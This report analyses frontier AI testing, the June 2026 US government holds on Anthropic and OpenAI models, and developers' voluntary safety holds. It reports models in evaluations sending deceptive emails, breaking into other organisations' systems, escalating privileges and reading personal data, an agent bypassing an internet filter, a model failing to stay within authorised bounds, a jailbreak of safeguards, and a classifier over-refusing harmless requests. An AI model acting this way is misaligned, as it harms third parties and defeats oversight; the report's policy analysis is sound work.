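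Since the summer, evaluators have also had to worry that the tests themselves could cause harm. Nolan reported that in July, during AISI's tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safety filters. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems after Irregular misconfigured an evaluation. AISI is now building network controls and live monitoring. Most of this work needs doing only once, but until evaluators finish it, a careful test will take longer to set up.

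### Short windows and deeper audits

Testers as well as campaigners complain about short windows. Like METR with o3, the American and British institutes warned that limited time and resources had restricted what they could find in their joint tests in 2024. A negative result from a short test is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities. If it really took two months to uncover some of GPT-4's, a one-week test would have missed them, and the developer would have released the model believing it had passed.

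The length of a testing period is a poor measure of its quality. Two weeks of testing with safeguards removed and plenty of computing power may reveal more than two months of typing questions into the public version. Automated attacks have also improved since GPT-4. OpenAI's defence of its shorter schedule is therefore plausible, though it would be more persuasive if outsiders had found the same risks in the shorter time.

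Brundage and colleagues emphasize auditors' access more than the length of testing. They propose that private auditors verify developers' safety claims using non-public information, including the model's internal workings, training records and interviews with staff. Most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers grant more access, they do so under individually negotiated contracts that give them considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Negotiating these contracts presumably takes time, so standard terms might make testing both deeper and quicker.

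Their proposal has four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors get greater access and examine the whole company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The proposal need not delay release by much. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. Only reviews triggered by a new release would have to fit into the launch schedule, and auditors who already knew the company could do them faster than newcomers. But there aren't yet enough auditors to do this, and the paper describes increasing their number quickly without losing quality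 as one of the most urgent problems.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the signatories of September's White House accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor model safety. The accord's milestones are calendar dates, not conditions for releasing a model. Illinois's yearly audits will add to demand for many of the same specialists from 2028, and outside evaluations for the EU already draw on them.

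### Testing regimes compared

| Regime | Time for testing | Mandatory? | Must release wait for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests in the US | No fixed length; OpenAI planned two final weeks of human attacks on GPT-5.6 | Mostly voluntary, but California can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework | Only if the framework makes the result a condition |
| Private outside testers in the US | About three weeks for METR on o3; reportedly under a week for some others | No | No |
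| CAISI agreements | No fixed length | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No fixed length | No | No; Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without it |
| Framework under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No | No approval needed, but a participant may wait for the access period to end |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | At least 20 business days is usually appropriate | Testing is mandatory for models with systemic risk; the Code is voluntary | Yes, until the developer judges the risks acceptable |
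| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Yearly | Yes, for large frontier developers | No |
| White House accord | Continuing, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No | No |

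## What happened when the US government held back two models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government kept the newest models of two companies from most of their customers. Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. These are the clearest cases so far of a government hold, a restriction on a model's availability ordered or requested by a government. Neither involved a frontier safety law. Each company released another new generation within two months, and the holds probably delayed work on later models by a few days at most.

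### Anthropic: 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* cites an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to stop the launch.

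Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same and get help with cyberattacks. According to the law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the weakness grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a narrow technique that turned up minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

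At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that night.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, as Fortune (2026) reported, and daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, and customers using it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon after.

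During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier was over 99% successful against the reported technique, and that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order, but Anthropic had every reason to present the finding favourably.

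### OpenAI: 26 June to 9 July

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the order against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, it opened the model only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Quartz, whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was doing this at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

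CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. Sam Altman described the talks with Lutnick and other officials as a "collaborative back and forth". Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) suggests that OpenAI used part of the wait to improve the product or its safeguards.

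Whether OpenAI needed permission is still in dispute. The company said it had received a green light, but a White House official told Axios that the administration had given no such approval because none was necessary (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI waited until officials had finished, so the legal distinction made little difference to its customers.

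The 13 days for GPT-5.6 are a less certain measure of delay than Anthropic's 19. Fable 5 was already on sale when the order arrived, so it was clearly ready. Without the request, OpenAI might have put GPT-5.6 on general release on 26 June, or it might have wanted another week of human testing anyway. The model could also have been ready sooner. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quoted an outside tester on 8 July who had been using it for months, though perhaps in earlier versions.

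### Who lost access, and for how long

| Group | What they lost | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users on Anthropic's own services | Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 19 |
| Fable 5 users on other companies' clouds | Fable 5 | 12 June to shortly after 1 July | slightly over 19 |
| More than 100 approved US institutions | Mythos 5 | 12 to 26 June | about 14 |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 12 to 26 June for Mythos 5 | about 14 |
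| Other Mythos 5 partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | 12 June to some time after 9 July | at least 27 |
| Most OpenAI customers | GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 |
| OpenAI's first preview partners | nothing | | 0 |
| People using older models from either company | nothing | | 0 |

Mythos 5's foreign partners waited longest. Lutnick had lifted the export controls on 30 June, but Anthropic was still working with the government on who else could have the model, and Quartz reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations had it. Semafor had earlier reported US concern that some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* noted that OpenAI widened its preview worldwide just before the launch, so some of its customers waited slightly less than 13 days.

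Most people who used Claude or ChatGPT in June lost no model they had relied on for long. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout, and the public had used Fable 5 for only three days. Businesses that had connected their software to Fable 5 had more trouble. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every internal tool that might call the model, including any that switch to the newest version automatically, and to disable or reroute those tools.

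### An export-control letter and a request

Export controls govern what American companies may send abroad. They mostly cover physical goods and technical information, and in AI the government had used them mainly on chips. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig described the June letter as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

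Lawyers doubted that the powers stretched that far. The regulation the department cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raised the more basic problem that people who use Fable 5 over the internet receive answers but never see the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

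The government could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which Congress would hardly need if existing law already covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

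Ordinary export licences require review by other departments, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that they had not reviewed this order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of risk.

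The government issued no known order to OpenAI. It asked the company to hold back its model, and OpenAI agreed, two weeks after Anthropic had been forced to shut off its best models. Kessler told the same committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Because the bureau had just used those tools, its request to OpenAI was only partly voluntary.

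### What the holds imply for safety laws

The two holds came from a trade power and an informal request. Neither relied on California's SB 53, which was in force in June, or on any other frontier safety statute, so these 32 days are not evidence that such laws delay AI. The holds are the two longest interruptions that the US government is publicly known to have caused.

The holds do support a narrower objection, to laws that would give officials the power to approve each release. In June, officials chose which customers could have a model, reportedly approving OpenAI's customers case by case. TechSpot pointed out that outsiders didn't know what made a customer eligible. A licensing law could make that discretion permanent or limit it, depending on how the law is written.

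Many critics of the order, including the company it applied to, wanted more law. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair, transparent process set up by Congress and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to write standards. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked what would justify restoring the model, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

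That last question matters most for the length of the delay. If a statute had required officials to send Anthropic their evidence in writing and give it two weeks to respond, Anthropic might have trained the new classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale, and customers might not have lost access. But the jailbreak would have remained exploitable for two more weeks. Whether that risk would have been worth taking depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, which the two sides disagreed about.

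A new law alone wouldn't prevent sudden orders, though, because the Commerce Department would keep its export powers unless Congress limited them. The executive order that set up a voluntary process was only ten days old when Lutnick sent his letter. Formal procedures can also be slower. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass defended the department by citing how quickly it had worked with Anthropic, with a partial return of Mythos 5 after two weeks. A mandatory 30-day wait before each launch would delay every new model for longer than the June order held back Fable 5. Companies would gain predictability, but its value depends on how often officials would otherwise intervene without warning.

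Free-market critics opposed using export controls at all. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that such controls work only on goods that pass through physical chokepoints, and software does not. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the order could undermine the administration's aim of staying ahead of China, since Chinese-born researchers who lose access to the best models might return to China.

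Any estimate of future delay based on this case should also account for the existing conflict between the Defense Department and Anthropic. The department had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. OpenAI, which had talked to officials early and was on better terms with them, kept its preview partners and waited 13 days. Two cases aren't enough to tell whether the difference came from the models or the politics.

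### Did work on the next models slow?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 23 days after Fable 5 returned. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general release. Neither schedule has an obvious gap.

But the release date of Opus 5 is a weak test of whether the hold slowed development. The model went on sale six weeks after the order, so most of its training was probably finished before 12 June. Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, all released in September, are better tests because more of the work on them fell during or after the holds. They came out in quick succession, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they would have come out a week or two earlier without the holds.

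The order could have slowed research most directly by keeping Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models for about 14 days. The number of these employees is not public. If they were a third of the research staff, and each got a tenth less done with an older model, Anthropic lost about half a day of research. If they were half the staff and got half as much done, it lost three and a half days. Both estimates rest on guesses, but even the larger one is much shorter than the 19 days customers waited. A control that lasted a year could have a larger effect, since Rozenshtein warned that it would make foreign talent very hard to recruit.

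Anthropic also spent staff time on the talks and the new classifier. This probably took people from safety work on later models more than from training those models. In the month before launch, the company had already doubled the group building safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Money was not a constraint, given the company's cash reserves.

OpenAI had even less reason to slow down. The request concerned outside customers, and no account of it mentions limits on OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.6, so the company's researchers could presumably keep using the model during the delay.

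### What the holds cost

Anthropic has not published an estimate of the sales it lost. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, gives annual revenue run rates of $47 billion in May and $65 billion at the end of July, but notes that two readings so far apart cannot isolate the effect of the suspension. If Fable 5 would have added 5% to 25% to sales at the May rate, the 19 days cost Anthropic roughly $120 million to $610 million. The higher figure is about 5% of its second-quarter revenue. The same assumptions applied to OpenAI's reported run rate of $40 billion give $70 million to $360 million for 13 days.

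The prospectus doesn't narrow the range. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that orders like June's could recur and damage its reputation. The company also mentioned possible material revenue losses, but tied them to the government's actions against it in February. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* does not include the suspension among its reasons for the slow third quarter, though it does mention the rule that Anthropic keep customers' Fable data for 30 days.

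The hold also did no visible damage to Anthropic's share sale. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found in June that the ban had mainly worsened the worst-case outcomes, including a listing as late as 2028. After the controls ended, its central forecast was a November listing at a value of about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic listed in November, and its value passed $2 trillion on the first day.

The length of the hold understates its effect on customers, because Fable 5 was less useful after 1 July. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, and Fable 5 hands those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported complaints within days of the model's return that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

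OpenAI's customers also paid more than they needed to. OpenAI says Terra, the mid-sized GPT-5.6 model, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so a business that would have switched to Terra on 26 June paid double for about the same work for up to 13 extra days. OpenAI added that limited access keeps its best tools from the people who defend computer networks. That is a fair objection because the hold was meant to protect those networks, though some defenders were probably among the 20 partners.

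### Conditions for later releases

According to DW, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. He kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, staff to help with the tests and a significant amount of computing power. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which might keep officials and developers from disagreeing as widely about the next one. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result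 an uneasy truce.

These conditions may not have delayed anything yet. Opus 5 came out 24 days after the settlement, so a full 30-day review could not have started after the settlement and finished before the release. Either officials started earlier, or they took less time, or Anthropic judged that Opus 5 didn't advance the frontier enough to need a review. Much of the new testing may also replace testing that CAISI was already doing.

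OpenAI announced no comparable list. It said it would help the administration design a repeatable process for future models, which became the framework that officials finished in August and have not published. Lutnick's letter of 26 June setting terms for Anthropic records a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not elaborate, so outsiders don't know whether Anthropic may launch its next Mythos model while officials still object.

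## How long have developers held models back by their own choice?

Safety holds, in which a developer chooses to postpone or limit training, internal use or release for safety or security reasons, have lasted from about a week to about nine months. In 2026, Anthropic chose to keep its Mythos model from the general public for about four months, several times longer than the 19 days that the government's order kept Fable 5 off the market.

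Most of these voluntary holds affected one finished model or one kind of training while the developer's other work continued. The clearest delay to development is the one Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026, which moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. No frontier safety law set the length of any of these holds, and outsiders have little evidence for the dates beyond the developers' own statements.

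### The holds in date order

"Open-ended" in the table means the developer named a condition for ending the hold but no date. Some rows overlap, so adding the lengths together would count some time twice.

| Dates | What the developer held | Length | Reason it gave | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | OpenAI: release of the full GPT-2 | About nine months | Misuse | Release of smaller versions |
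| August 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI: release of GPT-4 | About seven months, partly ordinary improvement | Safety and alignment | Work on the model's quality |
| February 2025 | Anthropic: release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost a week | Possible help with biological weapons | Sales of older models |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic: general release of a Mythos-class model | Two to four months | Hacking ability | Internal use, a limited preview, new Opus models |
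| August 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to ready its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | Safety after the Hugging Face attack | Work on other models |
| Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Ten days to about five and a half weeks | Safety after the Hugging Face attack | Work on other models |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and some hacking tests | Several weeks | Models had broken into real systems | Other training; Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September |
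| From September 2026 | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Open-ended | An agent had got past internet controls | Work on less capable models |
| From September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| From 30 September 2026 | Google: general release of Gemini 4 Argon | Open-ended | Hacking ability | Releases of other Gemini 4 models |
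| September 2026 or earlier | Meta: release of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security | Unclear |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Theft of the model; alignment | Smaller-scale research |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Weak detection of misuse | Sales of existing models |
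| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model | Unclear | Testing and monitoring | Limited internal use |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days each | Time to study the model | Safety and security work |

### Holds before 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 but at first released only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the full one. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model in November, nine months after the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that treats such warnings as marketing, points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the research team that built GPT-2. OpenAI wasn't selling the model, so this delay is a poor guide to what a hold would cost a company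 today.

GPT-4's seven months were only partly a hold, since OpenAI was also improving the model.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a clearer case. In February 2025, shortly before the launch, Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were about to launch their own models, but he ordered more tests, a decision he called painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

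Anthropic was following its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models. If the tests had confirmed the worry, the policy would have required stronger safeguards, and if those weren't ready, Anthropic would have had to weaken the model or postpone its release. No frontier safety law applied at the time. The false alarm delayed the model by about a week, and a real one could have delayed it until the safeguards were ready.

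### Four months for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. The public got a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the preview in February. The typical lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index lasts less than half that time.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for about four months. He was answering the policy researcher Nathan Calvin, who had argued that Anthropic behaved like any other company racing to build the strongest AI. Amodei listed the hold among several decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money.

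The true length of the delay depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have launched Mythos, and accounts of Amodei's post differ on that. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), reports that Anthropic had finished training the model by February but hadn't yet perfected its protections against hacking. A Russian account, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), gives February as the planned release date.

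If Anthropic planned a February launch, all four months are release delay. If it had only finished training by then, it spent some of that time on the final tests and launch preparation that any model needs. Subtracting six weeks for that work shortens the hold from 15 weeks to about nine. Counting from the April announcement also gives about two months. Two to four months is a fair range, and even two months is longer than the two government holds in June combined.

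Amodei argued that the wait gave many companies time to prepare for AI models with strong hacking ability. But according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. The company's prospectus gives this some support. More than 80% of revenue in the latest quarter it covers came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A four-month hold could therefore use up much of the time in which a model earns the most. But the 80% includes revenue from customers who moved from an older Claude model to a newer one, so it overstates what each new model adds. Anthropic also had something new to sell throughout the hold on Mythos, because it released Opus 4.7 and 4.8 during that time.

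### Training pauses in August

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in August after finding that models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July and that Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three unnamed organisations on 30 July.

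On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Path to Astra* records that OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. That hold lasted ten days if it began with the announcement, or about five and a half weeks if it began when OpenAI disclosed the attack.

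GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted. OpenAI could hardly have finished such a run and tested the result in that time, so the run was probably meant for a later model. Any delay from the interruption would be a development delay that customers haven't yet noticed. The security restrictions that OpenAI put on Astra on 7 August are more likely to have delayed Astra itself. They can't have delayed it by more than the 27 days between the restrictions and the first customers' access, and they delayed it by less if the model still needed other work.

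Similar failures led to Anthropic's August holds. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports, citing the prospectus, that an error during hacking tests with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. While working on an impossible task, one of them found a stored password, made itself an administrator on another organisation's system, changed settings and read someone's personal data.

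Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, put the pause at several weeks. The pause didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5.1 the next day, though a later model may have missed some practice.

### Holds with no end date

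OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to block outside websites and questioned another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

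OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. Outsiders can't see whether that condition has been met, so they can't tell how long the pause lasted or be sure it has ended. The wire report that NDTV carried in late October described OpenAI's training pauses in the past tense, which is weak evidence that they were over by then.

Days later OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributed the decision to the model's failure, in internal tests, to stay reliably within what it was authorised to do. KTVU's list of incidents, published two months later, includes the halt but no later release. If OpenAI still hadn't released the model on 30 November, the delay had reached between 30 and 60 days, depending on the planned date.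 OpenAI may also replace the model with a newer one, which would make the hold a cancellation with no measurable length.

Developers may be holding back other models too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, cites unnamed people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said the companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale and considered them too dangerous for the public. The claim fits the announced holds, but it is third-hand.

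Google's restriction on Gemini 4 Argon affected only one model in the family. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November, the last of which, by Google's account, led an index of coding agents. It is unclear whether Argon had reached ordinary customers by then. But customers could buy a new Gemini 4 model about two weeks after Argon's announcement, so the hold denied them only what Argon offered beyond the other Gemini 4 models.

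Meta's hold is the hardest to measure. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. About six weeks earlier, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful.

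### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the longest deliberate delay to training. He described separate holds on pretraining, general release and internal use, plus a new waiting period for research. Headlines combined several of these decisions. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the six weeks as a delay to a release.

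Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November and will now start in January at the earliest. The company says the delay will be at least six weeks, which is about a third of a four-month lead. If pretraining starts in January, the delay could be as long as 13 weeks, from November 1 to January 31. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety and security progress fell short by January.

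Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives the fullest account of how Anthropic is using the delay. The company raised the standards it must meet before training, and Amodei denied that an incident, or a credible worry about one, had prompted this. It is setting up highly restricted computing clusters to make model weights harder to steal. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. Staff are also improving the data for pretraining and the environments for reinforcement learning, and checking new training methods for safety before using them.

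Only some of this work has to come before pretraining. A company needs to secure its clusters before it puts valuable weights on them, and to clean the pretraining data before the model learns from it. But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so staff could improve the reinforcement learning environments while pretraining runs. The security and data work is therefore more likely to have caused delay, and the rest would probably have fitted into the original schedule.

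Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to Business Today. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models for users) teams. More than 100 others are following, including several senior leaders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the first group moved indefinitely. If so, the teams that build the models will be smaller after pretraining starts, and the next model could arrive more than six weeks late. The moves could equally save time later if they prevent a security failure that would have stopped training.

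Under a new Anthropic rule, staff must wait 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. They may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Anthropic previously had a 24-hour review before wider use of a new model's agents, so the new rule is much stricter for capabilities research. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said the company might lengthen it.

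The 14 days can overlap with other work. If tests before internal use would have taken ten days anyway, the rule adds four. If Anthropic trains three or four qualifying models a year, its capability researchers will have the previous model instead of the newest one for 42 to 56 days a year.

Amodei gave fewer details about the other two holds, naming neither the models nor the dates. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. It had also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that Anthropic had kept updating Mythos and Fable in recent months. Fable 5.2 was generally released on 9 November, so if the pause began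 after that launch, it had lasted at most three weeks when Amodei announced it.

Amodei wants to slow down rather than stop because he thinks a halt would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. That gap matters because Anthropic's hold lasts until the same people judge the model safe enough to train.

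### Marketing, missed schedules and scarce chips

Tech Trenches argues that the November delay is impossible to check because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and the company decides for itself when the work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. The delay was described as a business risk before the share sale and as leadership on safety afterwards.

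The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real. As the blogger concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic very probably delayed something. Outsiders may eventually be able to confirm more. Johnson reported that METR, the security nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access. METR had already worked there from 12 August to 29 October, probably while Anthropic was deciding on the delay. But METR was studying the speed of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR thought most informative.

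Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The index company MSCI also added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares, and Tech Trenches couldn't say how much of the rise came from the essay. The rise is therefore poor evidence that announcing a delay makes a company more valuable and so gives it a motive to announce one.

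Amodei says openly that caution has commercial benefits. His "Race to the Top" theory holds that responsible practices attract staff and customers, which pushes rivals to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. On this theory, commercial benefits offset part of the cost of a hold, so a company known for caution would choose more holds than one that gets no credit for them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz saw no scheme behind the decisions on Amodei's list, but he thought other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, had forced several of them.

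A shortage of chips could be one of those considerations. Anthropic was short of computing for much of 2026. Limiting a large model to a few partners saves capacity, and postponing a pretraining run leaves chips free for paying customers. No public evidence shows that the shortage drove either decision, and the company gave investors a security reason. But a company gives up less by holding back when chips are scarce, so it is more likely to do so then. A legal waiting period would also apply when chips were plentiful and the company would give up more by waiting.

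Other explanations have less support. One commenter quoted by Freedom Bunker claimed that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was passing off the delay as restraint, but offered no evidence. Nolan reported weekend rumours that the company had found a way for AI to break encryption, which might have given it a specific reason to stop. But Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours, some experts thought them overblown, and Amodei denied that any incident or safety concern was behind the delay.

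### Pressure from governments

Three of the holds can't be reactions to frontier safety laws, because GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all came out before any such law applied. The Mythos hold began after California's SB 53 took effect, but SB 53 requires no waiting period, and the model's hacking ability gave Anthropic a good reason of its own for caution.

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August are more closely linked to the law, because the company had promised stronger safeguards for such a model and California can fine it for breaking that promise. But the fine is tiny, and OpenAI's models had just attacked another company in public view. Embarrassment and fear of a worse attack are enough to explain the restrictions, and the evidence can't show how much the law added.

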